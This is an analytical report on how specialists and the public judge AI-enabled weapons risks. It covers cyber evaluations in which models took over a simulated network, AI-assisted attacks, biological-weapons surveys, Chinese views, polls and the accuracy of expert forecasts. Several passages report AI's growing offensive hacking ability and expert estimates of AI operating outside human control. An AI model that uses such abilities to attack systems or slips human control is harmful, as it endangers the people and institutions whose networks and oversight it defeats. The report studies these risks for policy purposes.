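AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Larger budgets or a human guide could improve the models' performance. But the setup error and the lack of a security team mean that the results may also overstate what the models would achieve against a well-run company. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh said that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

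*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, also found a jump in ability. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular did this work with OpenAI, so its evidence is not independent in the way AISI's is, but both evaluations found that attacking ability rose sharply within months.

Neither evaluation measured the offence-defence balance, because nobody was using AI to defend the networks. A direct test would have one group of models find and repair a network's vulnerabilities before a second group attacked it. Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument suggests that the result would depend on how thorough the first group was. A second version of the test could usefully require the defenders to get approval for each repair, as real ones often must.

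The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. The attackers exploited known weaknesses, and their tools did nothing that ordinary attackers could not do, but the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. This is close to what IST's respondents had predicted, and it resembles the version of the ten-flaw example in which defenders leave half of the flaws open.

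Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said AI also appeared to have enabled the November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The investigation continues and the government has not named the tools or methods, so this case is weaker evidence than the general trend.

Defenders have also had successes. Two British pilot schemes used advanced AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. It is hard to judge how much this improved security without knowing how many flaws remain.

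According to the NCSC's figures for the year to August 2026, 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began with one of four old problems, so repairs would help most there. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* lists the four as flaws in public-facing software, deceptive messages, misuse of real accounts and weak remote access. The NCSC helped with 337 attacks that year and considered 80 of them nationally significant.

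Defenders may have a temporary advantage because companies limit what their best models will do for the public. That advantage lasts until similar abilities appear in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that in 2025 open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best models in cyber tests and that the gap has since narrowed. AISI cautions that open-weight models may not match the most recent jumps as quickly.

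The Federation of American Scientists proposes delaying wide access to AI abilities that mainly help attackers while giving defenders better AI tools. This fits Lohn and Ji's view that restricting access works only briefly, as long as the delay is meant to give organisations time for repairs. The delay does little for organisations that do not make those repairs.

### Biological and chemical weapons

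Only 25 people, mostly CBRN experts, answered IST's section on biological and chemical weapons. Thirteen of them (52 percent) thought that AI favours offence, eight of them strongly. Three (12 percent) thought that it favours defence, six saw the two advancing in rough balance and three were uncertain. If one of the thirteen had answered differently, there would have been no majority.

Respondents worried more about biology than about chemistry. Sixty-four percent were very or extremely concerned that AI worsens the problem of biological research that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends, compared with 41 percent for chemical research. One respondent's reason was that biology "replicates and expands". A third of respondents thought AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons, and another 37 percent expected it to do so within two or three years. Only 12 percent thought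 it probably never would.

One argument for expecting AI to favour attackers is that defenders cannot always use a better model to undo what a worse one has done. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that even a very capable model for predicting proteins might not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a weaker model. The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect. A software company can write a repair and send it to millions of computers overnight, while a new vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it.

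Garfinkel and Dafoe's model may therefore be less reassuring about biology. In the model, defenders eventually win because the number of flaws is limited and finding one is enough to close it. But there are many possible diseases, and identifying one does not cure it. Defenders may do best with measures that work against many diseases at once, such as spotting an outbreak early. IST's respondents seem to have thought similarly. When asked which use of AI would do most to reduce the threat, nine of the 25 chose disease surveillance and early warning, five chose checking orders for made-to-order DNA, and five chose developing medical treatments faster.

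The specialists disagree mainly about which stage of making a weapon is hardest. Most respondents accepted that AI can already help design dangerous pathogens and that this ability is improving quickly. Some found that alarming in itself, while others said that design is the easy part and that producing, storing and effectively spreading a weapon are much harder. One wrote that custom design is "not nearly as important" as these practical steps.

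The answer to this dispute affects who poses the main threat. If design is the bottleneck, AI could give small groups an ability they lack today. If production is the bottleneck, states with laboratories and trained staff remain the greater danger, and AI helps small groups only if it can teach them practical skills. The respondents also disagreed about whether to worry more about small groups or states.

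*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI can teach those skills to novices. Among 153 participants working in a real laboratory, help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This supports the sceptics, because written advice evidently did not replace hands-on experience. The trial is also stronger evidence than an opinion survey, since it measured what people did.

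The trial does not settle the dispute. Its models dated from mid-2025, and AI has advanced a great deal since. A trial with 153 people can also miss a modest effect. It tested only beginners, so it does not show how much AI would help a trained biologist or a state programme, and it did not test design. Respondents who expected the risk to rise within two or three years could accept the result without changing their minds, but it is harder to reconcile with the view that AI was already putting weapons within reach of beginners.

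Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said on 5 December 2026 that the agency was tracking "potentially catastrophic risks" from rogue actors who might use AI to develop chemical, biological or autonomous weapons. MI6 may have secret evidence for this, but CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports no specific case, so outsiders cannot judge how strong that evidence is.

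### The 21 percent estimate

MIT's Delphi panel estimated a 21.0 percent chance of catastrophic harm from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks by late 2030. Saeri and colleagues report that the estimate was still above 10 percent if governments and companies took some practical precautions. The 95 percent confidence interval for the main figure, 15.1 to 27.5 percent, describes uncertainty about the panel's average, so most experts' own estimates did not necessarily fall within it.

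The category combines cyber, autonomous and CBRN weapons, so we can't tell from the 21 percent figure whether the panel feared a pandemic, a drone swarm or a wave of hacking. The category also overlaps with "dangerous capabilities of AI systems", which the panel rated at 21.5 percent. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could plausibly belong to both, so adding the two figures would count some disasters twice.

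The word "catastrophic" is broad too. It covers more than a million deaths, but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion, even if nobody dies. Equating the two values each death at $100,000, while American regulators typically value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so the financial threshold is much easier to reach. Under LEAP's median forecast for slow AI progress, the cybercrime losses that Americans report to the FBI would total more than $100 billion by 2029. Much of that would be fraud that has little to do with AI weapons, but it shows that losses can reach this size without a civilisation-threatening event.

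Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on one kind of harm, perhaps because money is easier to estimate, and that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. They describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not tested predictions. Their scale also leaves a gap between severe financial losses ($100 million to $10 billion) and catastrophic ones (above $100 billion), so a loss of $50 billion has no obvious place.

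LEAP asked about a much higher threshold, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, and got much lower numbers. The median expert put the chance by 2030 at 0.08 percent if AI progresses slowly and 1 percent if it progresses rapidly. These figures rose to 1 and 5 percent by 2050, and to 2 and 10 percent by 2100. The forecasts cover every way AI might cause such a disaster, including ones that involve no weapon. They are also medians, while MIT's figure is an average that a few extreme answers can raise.

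## Whom the surveys leave out and how accurate expert forecasts have been

All respondents to IST's survey were based in the United States, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that the results probably do not reflect opinion in other countries. CFR's respondents were mostly North American. Neither survey is much evidence of what specialists in Beijing, Delhi or Nairobi think. Outsiders know those specialists mostly through their articles and the meetings they attend.

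### Specialists in China

Chinese officers and defence engineers write about military AI in technical and strategic journals, while scholars at universities and state think tanks write more about diplomacy. The state employs nearly all of them, so they are independent of the American labs but not of their own government.

American researchers have mostly studied Chinese officers and engineers. A CSET study covered 59 articles that officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), defence engineers and academics published between 2020 and 2022. These writers saw AI as a unique chance to catch up with the American armed forces or overtake them, but many feared that the PLA was behind. An earlier CSET study also found that Chinese experts rated American AI above their own. IST's practitioners similarly worry that rivals will use AI to erode American superiority. *The People's Liberation Army's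 Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a more recent RAND study, finds that many PLA decision-makers now expect major difficulties in fitting AI into their forces, including new weaknesses that an enemy could exploit.

Chinese and American specialists seem to agree most about escalation. Bresnick's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (2024) reviews more than 50 Chinese articles, most by authors with ties to the PLA or the defence industry. Nearly every article that dealt with escalation argued that AI would make it harder to control, because fighting would speed up and machines might behave in ways nobody could explain. Some authors feared an accidental nuclear war. Official Chinese military theory, by contrast, holds that skilful leaders can control a crisis and even gain from it. Bresnick found no sign that Beijing would soon change its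 guidance. He works at CSET, so the articles he reviewed may overlap with the 59.

The clearest difference is over nuclear weapons. IST's respondents most feared an accident. Chinese analysts fear accidents too, but they also fear that American AI could take away China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, known as a second strike. Yuan (2026) explains why in *China and AI-Military Integration*. AI could help American satellites and other sensors find Chinese launchers on land and at sea, precise missiles could destroy them, and better missile defences could stop many of the weapons that survived.

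Suppose, with invented numbers, that China has 100 launchers with one missile each, that an American attack destroys every launcher it finds, and that American defences can stop eight missiles. If the sensors find 60 launchers, 40 missiles survive and 32 get through. If AI helps the sensors find 90, ten survive and two get through. Finding 50 percent more launchers cuts the number of missiles that get through by 94 percent. An American planner might see the same software as a better warning system or a way to check arms treaties.

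The analysts Yuan reviews also value AI because it shortens the time a commander needs to decide, but they worry that the same effect will leave leaders too little time in a nuclear crisis.

The diplomatic scholars are easier to follow because some of them write for foreigners. After Donald Trump visited China in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start official talks on AI. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter from a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, summarises what several scholars published that month:

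- Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks that talk of an "AI race" weakens incentives for safety and deepens mistrust. She wants narrow cooperation, such as exercises on AI accidents, partly because one side could mistake the other's malfunction for an attack.
- Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, would extend the American-Chinese statement on human control of nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and wants agreed red lines instead.
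- Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says China would exchange safety information but would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that Washington defined alone. She also wants poorer countries to have a say.

Xiao's complaint about the race label resembles Paul Scharre's, and Sun's view is compatible with that of the 89 percent of IST's respondents who opposed letting AI control nuclear command autonomously. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reports that Chinese experts have identified opportunities for AI in nuclear command. Cai's demand for equal treatment has no obvious counterpart in IST's results, since the survey mostly asked about American interests and policy. Concordia AI favours cooperation, so its selection may include too few Chinese sceptics.

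Opinion in China about losing control of AI appears to be changing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a large state-affiliated think tank accepted the danger but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it considered loss of control unlikely in the near term. By comparison, the median respondent to IST's survey put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33 percent. Since that ranking, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, another state think tank, has warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. China's AI regulator flagged the risk in September 2026, according to *AI Safety in China*.

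Chinese and American experts also meet in unofficial talks, where they can discover that they use the same word for different things. Tsinghua CISS, the centre where Xiao and Sun work, discusses the need for shared terms in a podcast on these talks. The official talks in Geneva in 2024 had a more basic mismatch. Washington sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while Beijing sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank. Carnegie concludes that the meeting made no meaningful progress, but Concordia AI credits it with the statement on nuclear weapons later that year. The two governments evidently disagreed about what kind of expert the subject required, and a survey that invited "AI experts" in both countries could likewise get a different kind of expert from each.

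### India, Africa and Latin America

Nobody appears to have surveyed specialists on military AI in India, Africa or Latin America. Just under a fifth of the Atlantic Council's 447 respondents, fewer than 90 people, came from the Global South. They expected China to be more powerful in 2036 than the other respondents did, but most of them were probably general strategists rather than specialists on military AI.

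Governments' statements give a partial picture. Latin American and Caribbean states called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons at a meeting in Costa Rica in February 2023, and West African states did so in Sierra Leone in April 2024. Some scholars from these regions share that goal and emphasize the people who would suffer most. Thompson Chengeta, an African specialist in international law, argues that existing law is inadequate. Wanda Muñoz, a Mexican disarmament specialist, has written with colleagues about the danger to people with disabilities, whose movements or equipment a weapon's software might misread. By contrast, IST's list of concerns about military AI mainly covered command, escalation and control.

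India does not fit this pattern. Its government joined Russia, Belarus and Mali in voting against the UN General Assembly's 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons, because it wanted to keep the subject in the expert group that Amandeep Singh Gill once chaired. India has two nuclear-armed neighbours, while Costa Rica has had no army since the 1940s, so it is misleading to speak of a shared "Global South" opinion on weapons. Governments' votes are also weak evidence of what independent specialists in those countries think.

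### Machine-learning researchers and lab employees

AI researchers objected strongly to some military uses of AI when last surveyed in detail. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, including Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. In September and October 2019, 524 of them (17 percent) answered at least part of the survey.

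Each respondent judged two of three military projects, chosen at random, so at most about 350 people judged any one of them. Of those who judged lethal autonomous weapons, 58 percent strongly opposed other researchers working on them, compared with 20 percent for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6 percent for military logistics. On average, respondents slightly supported the logistics work. They objected much more to particular uses than to working with the armed forces in general.

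Thirty-one percent said they would resign, or threaten to, if their employer decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. People do not always do what they say they would in a survey, but some protests have worked. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's part in Project Maven, and Google did not renew the contract. In the survey, 59 percent supported that decision and 9 percent opposed it. By July 2025, however, the Pentagon had awarded new contracts to four AI companies, including Google.

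No newer survey of machine-learning researchers appears to have repeated these questions. The MIT Delphi study asked AI experts how likely weapons were to cause a catastrophe, but someone can think a weapon dangerous and still want their own country to have it. The 2019 answers predate ChatGPT and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It is hard to guess how opinion has moved since then, because the war may have made defence work more respectable, while better AI may have made autonomous weapons more frightening.

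Evidence about lab employees is even thinner. Zhang and colleagues found broadly similar attitudes to military work among researchers in different kinds of workplace, which suggests that industry staff were not much keener on weapons than academics. In 2026, more than 1,000 lab employees signed a letter warning that AI development could outrun people's ability to understand or control it. The letter was about the pace of research, so a signatory might support or oppose AI weapons. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what its management would accept, but its engineers may have held different views.

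### How the American public differs

Zhang and colleagues compared their respondents with a representative sample of 2,000 American adults surveyed in 2018. The two groups differed most on the armed forces and China. On a scale from 0 to 3, researchers working in the United States rated their trust in the American military to shape AI in the public interest at 0.73, while the public rated theirs at 1.56. The public rated the need to manage risks from competition with China at 2.52, and the researchers rated it at 1.77. Researchers with a first degree from China rated it at 2.26, and those educated in Europe at 1.59. The wording of the question may explain part of the gap, because some researchers may have thought the danger was real but doubted that companies and governments could manage it.

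Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* reports a newer poll, in which Gallup asked 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025 whether the United States should develop AI-enabled weapons. Forty-eight percent were opposed and 39 percent in favour. When respondents were asked to suppose that another country was building such weapons, support rose to 53 percent, and strong support rose from 12 to 25 percent.

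At least 14 people in every 100 therefore changed their answer without being told anything new about the weapons. A campaigner for a ban could accurately quote the 48 percent, and a defence official the 53 percent. The people who switched could consistently prefer a world without AI weapons and still want to match a rival that has them. In the simple game described earlier, that preference makes both shared restraint and a race possible. But their answers depended heavily on the condition in the question. Almost nobody knows for certain what rival armies are building, so a politician who says that China is ahead may produce the majority that Gallup found. A question that supposed other countries had agreed to stop might have moved opinion in the opposite direction.

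Gallup conducted the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit founded by Eric Schmidt that urges the United States to compete harder in technology. ARI (2026) is a poll from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group on the other side of the argument. Morning Consult interviewed 2,200 adults for it in March 2026, during the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and three-quarters supported limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. One of the group's leaders had just signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. The two polls' results are compatible, because a person can want the United States to build AI weapons and also want limits on them.

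| Group | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers, 2019 | Should researchers work on lethal autonomous weapons? | 58 percent strongly opposed |
| American practitioners, 2026 | Which red lines would you propose? | 56 percent chose lethal autonomy without human authorisation |
| American adults, 2025 | Should the country develop AI-enabled weapons? | 48 percent opposed, 39 percent in favour |
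| The same adults | And if another country was building them? | 53 percent in favour |
| American adults, 2026 | Should there be limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons? | Three-quarters in favour |

The 58 and 56 percent figures can't be compared directly, because one measures objections to a colleague's research and the other measures the popularity of an item on a list. To learn whether specialists are more cautious than the public, researchers would have to ask both groups the same question in the same month.

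### Philip Tetlock's tests of political experts

People can eventually check experts' predictions about what a technology or a rival will do. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began doing this systematically in the 1980s, collecting forecasts from 284 people who analysed politics and economics for a living. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he reported that specialists struggled to outperform well-informed people from other fields. They also had trouble beating a simple rule that predicted events, such as changes of leader or policy, from how often they had happened before. Experts who explained most events through one big idea did worse than those who drew on several.

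In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues say that some reviewers were wrong to conclude from Tetlock's book that experts were no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. The book also did not test whether forecasting more than five years ahead is hopeless, so they went back to questions that Tetlock had asked in 1988 and 1997. Forecasters had estimated the chance that various countries would officially declare themselves nuclear powers, with proof of at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they had also predicted changes to national borders. All the outcomes were known by 2022.

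In a study by Tetlock and colleagues, specialists made more accurate forecasts than generalists about the spread of nuclear weapons but not about borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on borders. The study had small samples, a crude definition of an expert and a rushed schedule, and Tetlock and colleagues call it a way to start a conversation. For military AI, it suggests that expertise helps more on some topics than others, and that nobody can tell which without checking forecasts against outcomes.

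Tetlock and colleagues also point out that specialists whose careers depend on a danger have a reason to exaggerate it. A fair test therefore has to count false alarms as well as correct warnings.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, with which Tetlock is affiliated, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants included specialists and superforecasters. They went through four stages of forecasting and debate, and the organisers rewarded accurate predictions and arguments that improved other people's predictions, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

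By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups had badly underestimated how well AI systems would perform. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the results AI systems achieved.

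| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4 percent | 9.3 percent |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25 percent | 7.2 percent |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5 percent | 20.1 percent |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6 percent | 2.3 percent |

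The specialists look more accurate here, but they also expected more progress in green technology, where there was little. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median specialist had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Specialists may simply expect more change than other people do, which makes their forecasts better only when change comes.

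Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a group of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters could not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or figures that moved slowly, which suited those rules. The no-change rule must have done badly on AI, where scores rose fast.

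The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant, roughly the gap between an average performer and one who beats five people in six. This gives a minister good reason to prefer the median answer of a well-chosen panel to the opinion of one famous expert, at least on questions that do not split the panel into two camps.

In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, so the results so far favour neither optimists nor pessimists about catastrophe. Someone who is good at predicting next year's test scores may have no special insight into whether AI will kill millions of people by 2100.

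Much of this evidence comes from one circle of researchers, and Open Philanthropy helped fund Tetlock's long-range study. The tests are still more informative than a reputation, because the forecasters gave numerical forecasts before anyone knew the answers.

Forecasters can also make predictions outside their field. In the Atlantic Council's survey, 58 percent of the strategists expected China to be the leading economic power by 2036. Two of the Council's own economics staff, Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin, replied that this was very likely wrong, since China's growth has slowed and some economists have pushed their forecasts of when it will take the lead back to the 2040s.

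### Two forecasts about AI in conflict

Few forecasts about military AI can be scored, because they seldom include a date and a clear test. The 2015 open letter from Buenos Aires predicted that deploying weapons that find and attack people without human intervention would be "feasible within years, not decades." This appears to have been right, since the maker of the Lupynis drone says that the drone's software can choose targets as well as steer. But the forecast was so loose that it would have counted as correct if such weapons had become feasible at almost any time before the mid-2030s.

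The UK's AI Security Institute made a riskier prediction, that no model released in 2026 would take over its Zero Energy network, but GPT-6.2 Astra did. The network was civilian, but military hackers need the same skills. The institute had designed the network and tested earlier models on it, so few people were better placed to judge. Like the 2022 forecasters, it expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. If experts keep making this mistake, the IST respondents' typical guess of 2032 for human-level AI is more likely to be too late than too early.

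The institute's claim proved wrong, but the institute deserves some credit for making one that events could refute. Vagueness alone is not a good reason to rate the 2015 signatories as better forecasters.

### Judgements that nobody can score

Much of what surveys ask for is value judgments rather than forecasts. The statement that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons cannot be checked against later events, and a good forecasting record gives nobody more authority to make it. Tetlock's findings therefore do not discredit the 96 percent of IST's respondents who agreed with it. However, if red lines are purely a matter of right and wrong, specialists have no special authority over them, and the adults in Gallup's poll have as much right to an opinion as the 111 practitioners.

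Most opinions about weapons mix values with predictions. Of the two main objections to autonomous weapons, only the one that they cannot tell soldiers from civilians rests on a factual claim that tests could disprove. Surveys could separate values from predictions by asking people what evidence would change their minds, but IST did not ask this for its list of red lines. Specialists can contribute most on the factual questions, where others can also check their claims.

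IST's question about acceptable risk needs the same treatment, because a respondent's limit is a value judgement, while the estimate IST compared it with is a forecast. Even the forecast is hard to score. If no catastrophe happens by 2050, someone who said 2 percent and someone who said 30 percent can both claim to have been right.

Readers can at least check whether such estimates are consistent. Tetlock and colleagues give the formula for a constant risk. If an event has probability f in each period, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is 1 − (1 − f)^T. A 1 percent chance of nuclear war each year therefore means a 63.4 percent chance over a century, although many people would guess much less.

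The same formula applies to the MIT panel's estimate of a 21 percent chance of catastrophic harm from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks within five years. If the risk stayed the same in each five-year period, the chance over 25 years would be 1 − 0.79^5, or about 69 percent. An expert who accepts 21 percent but finds 69 percent absurd must believe the risk will fall, and it is fair to ask what will reduce it.
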